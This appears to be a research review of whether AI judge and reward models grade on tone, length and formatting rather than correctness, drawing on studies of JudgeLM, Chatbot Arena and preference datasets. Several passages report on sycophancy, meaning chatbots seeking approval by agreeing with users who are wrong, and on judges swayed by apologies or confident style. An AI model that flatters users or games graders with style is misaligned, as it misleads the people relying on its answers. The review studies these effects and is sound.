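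Auto-J's training data excluded GPT-4's pairwise labels when they conflicted with human votes. This should remove many of GPT-4's peculiar tastes, but not the ones that human voters share. Auto-J's developers wrote criteria for each kind of request and showed them to GPT-4, but left them out of the judge's input because an early version that received the criteria often just paraphrased them. The code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), gives the general criteria in full. They include accuracy and text quality, which covers grammar, fluency, and consistency of style and tone. For exam questions that need reasoning, GPT-4 had to work out its own answer before judging, a sensible precaution that JudgeLM's method lacks.

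Auto-J's explanations sometimes cite tone. In one example, a user asks for an email telling family about Thanksgiving flights. Auto-J prefers the reply it describes as more casual and friendly, and the human voter chose the same one. A friendly tone is a good reason to prefer an email to family, and becomes a problem only if Auto-J also favors it in answers to technical questions, such as those about search algorithms.

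Prometheus 2 makes this less likely because its criteria change from one example to the next. One rubric may cover whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss, while another may have nothing to do with style. The original *Prometheus* data also keep answer lengths similar across the five scores, so that length alone does not reveal the grade. Tone might need similar care, because if GPT-4 makes its deliberately bad answers sound careless, the judge can still learn to grade the carelessness. Themis, a more recent judge model, also has criteria in its prompts. Themis's developers chose 81 of them with GPT-4's help, spread over ten kinds of task, according to *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025).

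JudgeLM's training examples all listed the same four criteria, so the model could learn to reproduce GPT-4's scores without relying much on that list. Nothing in training required it to learn how scores should change if the criteria did. This may explain why replacing "helpfulness" with "factuality" did not fix its grading of the student answers.

### Three routes for tone

Tone could affect a judge model's scores because the instructions make it a criterion, as PandaLM's labelling prompt did with formality, but JudgeLM's instructions did not include tone. "Helpfulness" is vague. It could include a pleasant manner, but it could equally mean that the answer solves the problem.

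A judge may also learn the unstated tastes of whoever labels its training data. A person may vote for a warm reply without noticing why, or GPT-4 may give an extra point for elegant phrasing when scoring helpfulness. Several analyses of preference data have tried to measure how strongly human and model raters favour particular styles.

Finally, a judge could learn to use tone as a shortcut. Suppose raters' preferences depend only on correctness, but the courteous answers in the training pairs are correct more often. A judge that has trouble recognising correct answers can then improve its predictions by rewarding courtesy.

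The three causes need different remedies. If the instructions are at fault, a developer can rewrite them and collect new labels. If the raters' unstated tastes are at fault, the developer needs different raters. Neither change would help much if the judge has learned to use courtesy as a shortcut for correctness. The developer would then need training pairs in which the more courteous answer is the less correct one, or a judge that can recognise a correct answer more reliably.

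### Inheriting a teacher's taste

There is direct evidence that judge models inherit preferences from their teachers, the models that label their training data. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of one small model, Mistral-7B, on the same pairs of answers, with labels and explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Any systematic difference between the resulting judges should therefore come from the teacher.

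The main test used OffsetBias, a set of answer pairs. In each pair, GPT-4 had been prompted to write a worse answer that went off topic, made factual errors or left things out, and another model had written the better one. Guessing would pick the better answer half the time.

| Judge | Share of better answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no judge training | 32.2% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's judgements | 26.9% |
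| Trained on GPT-4's judgements | 18.2% |

The judge trained by GPT-4 chose GPT-4's bad answers more often than the judge trained by GPT-3.5, although it agreed slightly better with human votes on ordinary comparisons. Training on pairs from the Prometheus 2 data gave a smaller gap in the same direction (25.3% against 31.4%). On this evidence, judge training can make a model more likely to choose an attractive bad answer. But Mistral-7B chose the bad answer about two-thirds of the time before this training, so the training worsened an existing weakness.

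The second test compared the judges with people. When one of two answers came from GPT-4, human voters chose that answer 62.8% of the time. The GPT-3.5-trained judge chose it 66.5% of the time and the GPT-4-trained judge 75.3%. The human baseline matters because GPT-4's answers were often better, and an unbiased judge should have favoured them.

Zhu and colleagues considered a similar worry about JudgeLM but had no such baseline. They found that JudgeLM preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's in 59% of comparisons, preferred GPT-3.5's in 16% and rated the rest ties. They checked 500 of GPT-4's wins and judged 482 of them deserved, because the winning answers were more accurate, detailed and relevant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check counts detail as a merit, and JudgeLM may have learned its preference for detail from GPT-4. The check also leaves out the comparisons GPT-4 lost or tied.

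Liu and colleagues also tested whether the bias comes from the verdicts or the written explanations. They kept only the pairs on which both teachers had given the same verdict, so that only the explanations differed. The judge trained by GPT-4 still did worse on OffsetBias. They report that the gap shrank, but it shrank only on the Auto-J pairs and grew slightly on the Prometheus 2 pairs. Their attempts to reduce the bias gave a clearer result. Filtering out suspect verdicts raised the score from 18.2% to 27.4%. Having a second model rewrite the explanations instead raised it to 33.5%, and doing both raised it to 39.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

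The explanations may matter less for JudgeLM, which writes its scores before its reasons. The judges in this experiment wrote their reasons first, so a bad reason could lead directly to a bad verdict. JudgeLM still trained on GPT-4's reasons, which could have influenced its scores indirectly, but Liu and colleagues did not test JudgeLM or any other judge that scores first.

The study's examples suggest which preferences the judge inherited. In one, a user asks for two persuasive essay topics. One response names two, while the other offers two themes for a classroom debate, with several paragraphs of pros and cons. The judgement favours the debate themes for their vividness and depth of knowledge. In another example, from the training data, GPT-4 credits an answer with citing evidence when it only mentions climate change. Both judgements reward style over substance, but the style is elaborate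 rather than polite, and the study does not test the effect of courtesy separately.

### A shortcut in numbers

Tone can affect a judge model's grades even when the labels it was trained on are perfectly fair. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Let C be an answer's correctness and T its courtesy, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation in the training data is r. The labels depend only on C. The judge measures T exactly but has only a noisy estimate of C, given by X = C + noise, where the noise has variance s and is unrelated to C and T. A judge with poor knowledge of the subject has a large s.

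Suppose the judge scores each answer as aX + bT and training finds the weights that give the smallest average squared error in predicting C. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

a(1 + s) + br = 1

ar + b = r

Solving them gives

a = (1 − r²) / (1 + s − r²)

b = sr / (1 + s − r²)

The tone weight b is zero if the judge measures correctness perfectly (s = 0) or if tone is unrelated to correctness (r = 0). If the judge measures correctness imperfectly and courteous answers tend to be correct, tone gets some weight.

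In this example, r = 0.5 and s = 1, so the judge's view of correctness is half signal and half noise. We compare a wrong, courteous answer (C = −1, T = 2) with a right, blunt one (C = 1, T = −2). We then assume that a reference answer makes errors easier to spot and cuts s to 0.25. The last row of the table also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent for the two answers.

| | No reference, s = 1 | With reference, s = 0.25 |
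|---|---|---|
| Weight on correctness signal | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Weight on tone | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| Average score of wrong, courteous answer | 0.14 | −0.50 |
| Average score of right, blunt answer | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the wrong answer wins | 68% | 3% |

Without a reference, it takes 1.5 standard deviations of courtesy to offset one of correctness, but the wrong answer still usually wins because the difference in tone is so large. With the reference, it takes six standard deviations of courtesy, so style can influence all of this judge's scores but outweigh correctness only in extreme pairs.

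Using tone as a shortcut also improves the judge's average performance in training. Without a reference answer, a judge can account for 50% of the variation in correctness if it ignores tone and 57% if it uses it. Ordinary training therefore tends to preserve the shortcut, and a test with the same kind of answers would show an improvement.

The assumptions matter because language models can do more than add two weighted quantities, and they may learn to ignore tone when an error is obvious. Nobody has shown that r is 0.5 in JudgeLM's data, or even that it is positive for courtesy. T could equally stand for length, technical vocabulary or correct grammar, some of which seem more likely than politeness to go with correct chatbot answers.

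The calculation shows that a judge can learn to reward politeness without being trained on preference labels. If the better students wrote more courteously, a judge that was poor at detecting correctness would learn this shortcut even from exam scripts marked by flawless examiners. So even if JudgeLM did reward a polite tone, that would not show that GPT-4 or the people who trained it had preferred one.

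### Relative verdicts and absolute grades

Most of this evidence concerns which of two answers wins, whereas a student needs a grade. The difference is easiest to see in reward models, which developers usually train with the Bradley–Terry formula. If R is the number that the model gives to an answer, the formula sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Training adjusts the model to give the rater's preferred answer a high probability of winning. An answer with a reward of 2 has a 73% chance of beating one with a reward of 1, and the chance is the same for rewards of 102 and 101, because it depends only on the difference between them. The training data therefore cannot determine whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 102, or where the pass mark should be.

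JudgeLM's training doesn't use this formula. The model is trained to reproduce GPT-4's two scores as text, so it does learn a scale of sorts, on which an 8 differs from a 2. But GPT-4 scored the two answers together, and JudgeLM writes its second score after the first. Zhu and colleagues then evaluated JudgeLM mainly by converting its scores into a win, a loss or a tie. By that measure, scores of 9 and 8 count the same as 3 and 2, because both are a win for the first answer.

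The flower example shows how loose the scale can be. The answer that only repeated the list scored 8 in one position and 6 in the other. Another version of JudgeLM, trained with the reversed copies, gave it a 2 in both positions. That version picked the right winner and gave a believable score, but a test of agreement would have given the same credit to a judge that scored the better answer 8 and this one 7.

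Even GPT-4's scores have no fixed meaning. For Auto-J's single-answer examples, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list an answer's shortcomings and then combine the criticisms into a final rating from 1 to 10. Only 34 of 960 answers scored above 6.5. The answers came from the same kind of chatbots as JudgeLM's examples, and the prompt's focus on faults probably explains much of the severity. A judge model trained on these ratings would learn to treat a 7 as exceptional, which is of little use for deciding what a 7 should mean in a university course.

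A rubric can define what each score means. Prometheus was trained with descriptions of each score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that deserved a 5. Even so, Kim and colleagues considered scoring one answer harder than ranking two, because the judge has no other answer to compare it with.

JudgeLM's single-answer method compares a student's answer with a reference answer that already has full marks. The reference fixes the top of the scale, but it does not show how many points to take off when an answer is worse because it is shorter or because it is wrong.

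The method also uses the reference differently from JudgeLM's training. In training, the reference had its own labelled section above the two answers, and the prompt included an instruction to base the ratings on it. In single-answer grading that section is missing, and the reference is presented as a competing answer. Some training examples also had a reference in an answer's place, because Zhu and colleagues mixed references into the pool of candidates, but nothing in the prompt marked them as correct. It is therefore uncertain whether the reference reduces the noise as the calculation assumed.

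### From chatbot answers to student answers

Grading students instead of chatbots also changes which shortcuts work. In a mixture of 11 chatbots, a clumsily written answer quite likely comes from a weaker model, so clumsy writing is a useful sign of factual errors. A student may write clumsily only because they are working in a second language. The students who answered the computer science questions varied in their English, and some of those with weaker English may have known the material well.

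The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of the damage. If the judge keeps the weights of 0.43 and 0.29 that it learned without a reference, and tone varies as much among students as it did among chatbots but is unrelated to correctness, its scores account for only 41% of the variation in correctness, down from 57% in training. A judge that ignored tone would account for 50% in both settings. Relying on tone, which helped with chatbot answers, therefore adds error when grading students, and testing the judge on more chatbot answers would not reveal it.

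Tone hardly varies in most exam answers, so using it as a shortcut does little harm there. Vocabulary, length and grammar vary much more and would be more likely to skew the marks, although JudgeLM's nearly uniform marks are evidence against their influence too.

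## What people and models reward when they compare chatbot answers

Researchers have studied which traits raters favour by labelling the answers in preference data for traits such as length, warmth and accuracy, then calculating which ones best predict the winner. Most of these studies are observational, meaning they use existing chatbot answers rather than changing one trait while holding the others fixed. In most of these datasets, length predicts the winner far better than politeness does. The importance of accuracy is harder to measure because accuracy is difficult to label.

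### Errors that raters notice and miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied what a single quality score captures. The chatbots in the study are now very old, but the raters were people, so the findings are probably less outdated than the models.

Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. A second group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as a refusal, irrelevant material or a false statement. The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

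Six of the ten errors lowered a text's score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while making false statements or misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. The other four errors each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study provides little evidence about their effects. A text could therefore contain a false statement and still score well. Penalising refusals more heavily is reasonable when rating a chatbot, since a refusal gives the user nothing, but in an exam a false claim about the main point can be as bad as no answer.

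The raters also had trouble recognising factual errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them texts that a model had written for different requests. These texts were off topic but no less accurate, yet raters reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that raters formed a general impression first and let it influence their answers about specific errors.

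The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

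Raters who care about truth can still reward confidence, because confidence affects what they believe is true. A model trained on their verdicts could learn the same mistake, even if every rater was trying to be accurate. A preference for assertive answers could work against polite ones, however, because polite English often hedges ("you might want to check").

The results on complex language are closer to the complaint that Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues made about vocabulary. Ratings of complexity correlated with overall quality at 0.53, compared with 0.68 for assertiveness. In their own checks, the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts. Sophisticated wording was therefore a real but imperfect sign of accuracy in this sample, so a judge could learn from such data to use style as a shortcut.

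### Length, layout and tone in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has far more votes. It ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. In August 2024 the group behind the site added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B + g₁z₁ + … + g₄z₄))

Here S is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each g is the weight that best fits the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values for a feature by the sum of those values, then normalises the result. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

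In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and a tone label assigned by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the weights from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, length and layout | 2024, layout only | 2025, all features | 2025, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 | – |
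| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | – | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | – | – | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length affects which answer wins much more than formatting does. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong, assuming the analysis normalised by dividing by the standard deviation. The same advantage in lists, headers or bold text adds less than one percentage point. Lists seem more important when the analysis omits length, because long answers tend to contain more of them.

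Adjusting for length and layout changed the 2024 rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. These changes reflect all the style features together, so they don't show how much tone contributed.

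### The nearest thing to politeness

The weight for "positive" tone comes closest to measuring politeness. Chen and colleagues define this tone as friendly, supportive, pleasant and slightly cheerful. In the earlier example about quadratic complexity, the courteous Answer B would probably count as positive and the terse Answer A as neutral.

But politeness differs from a positive tone. "Neutral" covers anything calm, factual and straightforward, including a reserved but courteous reply, and neutral answers have a negative weight. A jokey, slangy reply could count as positive without being especially polite.

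The effect of tone also looks small. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the tone labels, so tone and length can't be compared precisely. If the labels are yes-or-no variables, a positive answer beats a neutral one from an equally strong model about 51% of the time, other things being equal. In the raw votes, positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time, and very positive answers did so 64% of the time. Much of that advantage probably comes from other qualities of positive answers, such as their length or the strength of the models that wrote them. When Chen and colleagues removed length and layout from the regression, the weight for very positive tone rose by almost half.

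Voters sometimes prefer a negative tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects requests such as "roast me", where the user wants a harsh reply.

In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) fitted a model of consumer choice to about 85,000 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. The model estimates the value of an answer's tone, readability and layout, as well as the value of the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Caoui combines these scores into an "intelligence index" from 0 to 100, on which the chatbots in the data ranged from about 8 to 73.

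When the analysis treats all prompts alike, a positive tone adds about 5 points to the index. The gain falls to 1.6 points for a typical prompt when preferences can vary by prompt. A positive tone would then win about 51% of comparisons against a neutral one, close to the Arena's own estimate. A tentative tone has a larger effect, lowering the index by about 6 points, which fits the crowdworkers' distrust of cautious texts.

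People also differ widely in how much they like a positive tone. Caoui's estimate of this variation implies that about 45% of users would prefer the neutral answer to the positive one, other things being equal. Pooled votes from such users would give a judge model conflicting training signals about warmth.

The index describes each chatbot as a whole, so Caoui shows only that voters prefer chatbots that are usually capable, not that they prefer whichever answer is correct. The task also matters. For coding, Caoui attributes 71% of users' gains from newer models to greater capability. For practical advice, tone, readability and layout account for at least 44% of the gains. Computer science exam questions are more like coding than practical advice.

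### Politeness and truthfulness in the same analysis

The best comparisons label both politeness and truthfulness in the same pairs of answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. The paper studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including politeness, friendliness and truthfulness, and could declare a tie on any of them.

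A regression then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 for a tie, and each a is that feature's weight. No single feature, including politeness, changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some checks. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

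These raters could value truth more than any one aspect of style and still prefer a false answer that had several stylistic advantages. In this formula, two features worth 3 points each almost exactly cancel one worth 6, so an answer could lose 6 points for being less truthful and recover them by sounding more authoritative and agreeing with the user.

More recent work makes the sycophancy finding look less damaging, since an answer that matches a user's beliefs may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, Community Alignment, using a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A preference for politeness could likewise be mistaken for a bias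 if raters reward politeness mainly in conversations that call for it.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested 40 traits, again including politeness and factual correctness. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer that showed more of a trait, or decided that the trait did not distinguish them. The researchers then calculated

strength = κ × relevance

where κ is Cohen's kappa between the trait labels and the human votes, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer. A strength of 1 means that the trait applies to every pair and always picks the winner, while a negative value means that voters tend to reject the answer with more of the trait.

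In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, the five most rewarded traits, with their strengths in parentheses, were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). Politeness, friendliness, enthusiasm and formality were not in the top five, so factual correctness was rewarded more than any of them. Politeness was not among the five most discouraged traits either, so its strength was between −0.03 and 0.10.

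An earlier run with a weaker labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have put politeness in the bottom five, along with refusals and an avoidant tone. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request, so voters who disliked the refusals could have appeared to dislike politeness.

Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial and value-laden subjects. Like Arena voters, its raters preferred long, confident and factually correct answers, but they also preferred politer and less casual language. Tact plausibly matters more in an argument about religion than in an explanation of a sorting algorithm.

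### The difficulty of labelling truth

These comparisons depend on how well a model can label each trait, and factual correctness is harder to label than style. In *Feedback Forensics*, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers to check Gemini's labels. When the researchers and Gemini both thought a trait applied, they chose the same answer 95% of the time for length and 87% for politeness, but only 64% for factual correctness.

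Labelling errors can make a trait look less important than it is. Suppose the errors are random and the human labels are right. If the model picks the correct side with probability p, the measured strength is only 2p − 1 times the true one. For factual correctness that factor is 0.28, and for length it is 0.90. Dividing the Arena results by these factors gives

factual correctness: 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39

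length: 0.16 / 0.90 = 0.18

On these assumptions, factual correctness would matter about twice as much as length, rather than somewhat less than length. The calculation is rough because the check used few pairs and the errors may not be random. If Gemini tends to label tidy, confident answers as more correct, some of the measured effect of factual correctness actually comes from style, as Findeis and colleagues themselves suggest. Observational studies therefore leave a lot of doubt about whether style outweighs correctness, even when the ranking of traits looks clear.

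When the two human labellers both saw a difference in politeness between two answers, they always agreed on which was politer, but they agreed on whether there was a difference barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.09). Many pairs of chatbot answers may be equally polite, in which case politeness would decide few votes even if voters strongly preferred it.

Any list of traits chosen in advance may also omit the one that matters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into a limited set of recurring features, and then describe the useful features in words. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One such concept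 is an answer of several paragraphs with headers. This finding suggests that a model trained on these data could also predict many of the preferences from a few simple concepts.

Votes reflect factual accuracy most clearly when answers contain invented facts. In *DecipherPref*, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the qualities people liked most varied between tasks and genres, but that people fairly consistently disliked outputs that were too brief, went off topic or contained hallucinated facts. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters gave little weight to factual errors, since raters can mark an answer down for an invented fact only if they notice it.

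### GPT-4 as a rater

JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's scores, so GPT-4's preferences are more relevant to it than those of Arena voters. Findeis and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 preferences on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo rated each pair. The table lists the five traits on which the raters differed most, with separate figures for the two sets of expert ratings and the two sets of non-expert ratings.

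| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were similar to people's, but slightly stronger. On the other 35 traits, including politeness and factual correctness, the raters' figures were within about 0.06 of one another. These data therefore give little reason to think that GPT-4 rewards politeness much more than people do.

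The preference for formal language gives more support to the part of Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues' explanation that concerns vocabulary. GPT-4-Turbo's figure for this preference is 0.17, higher than any of the human figures. But the difference is small, and GPT-4-Turbo is newer than the version of GPT-4 that labelled JudgeLM's training examples.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler rules than people. Consistency could also explain some of the gap, because GPT-4-Turbo is a single rater, while each human column combines many raters whose individual tastes and lapses of attention partly cancel out. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts could therefore fit the trait labels better even if its preferences were no stronger than a typical person's. The labels also came from another language model, Gemini, which may apply some of the same criteria as GPT-4 for what counts as formal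 or well structured.

The experts' figures are lower than the non-experts' on most of these traits. If expertise is the reason, votes from the general public are a worse guide to academic grading than votes from people who know the subject. A judge model trained on GPT-4's verdicts would learn from the rater that differs most from the experts on nearly every trait in the table.

People and models also differ in ways that have little to do with tone. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human and model judges while holding length and other features constant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about four percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. Other models were closer to people. Such differences could affect chatbot rankings but would rarely affect the grading of an algorithms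 exam.

### From votes to a trained judge

A regression on votes can't establish that raters reward tone for its own sake, because courteous answers may also be better answers. The Arena analyses give each chatbot one overall strength, which adjusts for the possibility that better chatbots are more cheerful, but not for the possibility that a chatbot writes more warmly or confidently when it knows the answer. In that case, the weight for tone would partly reflect correctness. Both LMSYS and Chen and colleagues warn, for this kind of reason, that their analyses are observational.

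Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. A complete explanation often needs more words than a superficial one, so holding length constant may hide part of what makes it better. Caoui makes this point about the Arena data. The estimated weight for length in those data ranges from 0.09 to 0.69, depending on how much the analysis allows tastes to vary. Because the largest style effect varies this much, small differences between the weights for tone deserve little confidence.

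A judge model may not learn every preference its raters have. If tone decides only one vote in a hundred, the model may not learn to favor it at all. But the shortcut described earlier could also make the model rely on tone more than the raters did.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on what preference models (also called reward models) learn from human choices. Their regression predicted 71.3% of human choices that it had not seen, about the same as a preference model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on the same data. The large model may still have learned more than the 23 features in the regression, because two models can be equally accurate while relying on different information. Those features also included truthfulness and relevance as well as style.

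They also used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select answers and train a chatbot, optimizing increasingly hard for high scores. Some forms of sycophancy became more common, while others became less so. Although the votes generally favored agreement, the preference model trained on them therefore didn't favor it uniformly.

JudgeLM has an even weaker link to these voters because its teacher was GPT-4. The preferences that stand out in these data are for length, formatting and confidence, so if JudgeLM learned a stylistic shortcut from chatbot comparisons, politeness is one of the less likely candidates. Settling the question requires making an answer more polite without changing its facts and checking whether the judge's score changes.

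## Experiments that change the tone or the facts

Most experiments that change an answer's tone while keeping its facts use chatbot answers. Some use student answers, and *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of the judge's instructions instead. Several also change a fact while keeping the rest of the wording, to test whether the judge detects the error.

### Sarcasm, brevity and a wrong fact

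Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, argue that judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. They started with a small chatbot's answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a prompted judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in several styles and keep every factual claim. For another version, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves. GPT-4o-mini was also the prompted judge. The last column of the table applies each loss to an invented starting score of 50.

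| Alteration | Share of score lost | What remains of a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bland wording | 8% | 46 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 43.5 |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 2 |

Sarcasm lowered scores far more than a false statement did, but it was also a much larger change to the answer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote whole answers in an obnoxious and irritating tone, whereas the wrong version contained one false statement in an otherwise unchanged answer. The experiment also doesn't show how often the judge detected that statement. A judge that detected one error in ten and penalized it heavily could produce the same 13% as a judge that detected every error and penalized each one slightly.

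Testing with sarcasm also covers only the rude end of the politeness scale. A judge model that marks down rude answers may not reward polite ones, and exam answers are rarely rude.

The bland version may be more relevant to the claim that judges reward rich vocabulary. Feuer and colleagues describe rewriting answers to make them repetitive and remove synonyms and unusual words, and they seem to call this version bland in their results. If so, removing the richer vocabulary lowered scores less than adding one wrong fact did.

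They also asked judges to rate each answer overall and on five criteria, without saying how much each criterion should count. Across four prompted judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They interpret these correlations as the judges' implicit weights.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. They compare chatbots' scores, and a better chatbot tends to improve on several criteria at once. The ratings also all come from the same judge, which may rate an answer's style highly because it rates the whole answer highly. A correlation of 0.999 is so high that the "style" and "overall" ratings may be measuring the same thing.

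### A polite closing and an apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, came closest to testing politeness by itself. They used 2,303 pairs of chatbot answers to requests about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and asked 11 prompted judges which answer was safer. In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy altered in a way that had no bearing on safety, so the right verdict was always a tie.

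One alteration added a closing offer of help, "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Another added an opening apology, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," but left the rest of the answer unchanged, so the chatbot still answered after saying it could not. A third made the answer longer without changing its meaning, and a fourth added a fake authoritative source.

The table gives net win rates for six of the judges. A score of 100 means the altered copy always won, −100 means it always lost, and 0 means the judge had no net preference.

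| Prompted judge | Closing offer | Apology | Longer wording | Fake source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −14 | 97 | −25 | −10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 83 | −14 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 67 | −12 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −17 | 46 | −5 | −4 |
| Command R | −4 | −49 | 8 | −48 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of all 11 | −2 | 46 | −7 | −11 |

The judges did not consistently favor the closing offer, which is purely a courtesy. The two that reacted most strongly, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, marked it down. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the offer to all of one chatbot's answers and compared them with another chatbot's. This changed the win rate by at most 2 percentage points for any judge.

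The apology had a large effect, but it is a poor test of politeness because it is also a refusal. Refusing a harmful request is usually safe, and refusals often begin with an apology, which is why Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the wording. Most judges seem to have treated the apology as a sign of safety even though harmful material followed it, and a judge could take the same kind of shortcut when grading. Command R, however, preferred answers without the apology.

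These judges were rating safety, so a judge grading correctness might respond differently to a courteous closing. The null result is still useful, because a general bias toward politeness should have had some effect on the safety ratings.

### Altered answers scored by JudgeLM

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested JudgeLM and five other judges in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They took 50 questions with highly rated answers and had GPT-4o write 11 altered versions of each answer. One version changed the tone, which they define to include politeness, and another added a factual error. Others added length, unnecessary detail, irrelevant references or mentions of gender. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three fine-tuned judges (JudgeLM, Con-J and CompassJudger-2, all with about 7 billion parameters) then scored each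 answer on its own from 1 to 10.

Factual errors caused some of the sharpest drops in the scores judges gave. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 4.00, GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. Longer wording lowered GPT-4o's average only to 8.78. JudgeLM gave the longer answers 8.80 and the more detailed ones 8.82, so it hardly penalised either. Gao and colleagues report that almost all the alterations lowered scores. They group tone with length, detail and step-by-step reasoning, and report that judges were less sensitive to these than to changes such as fake references.

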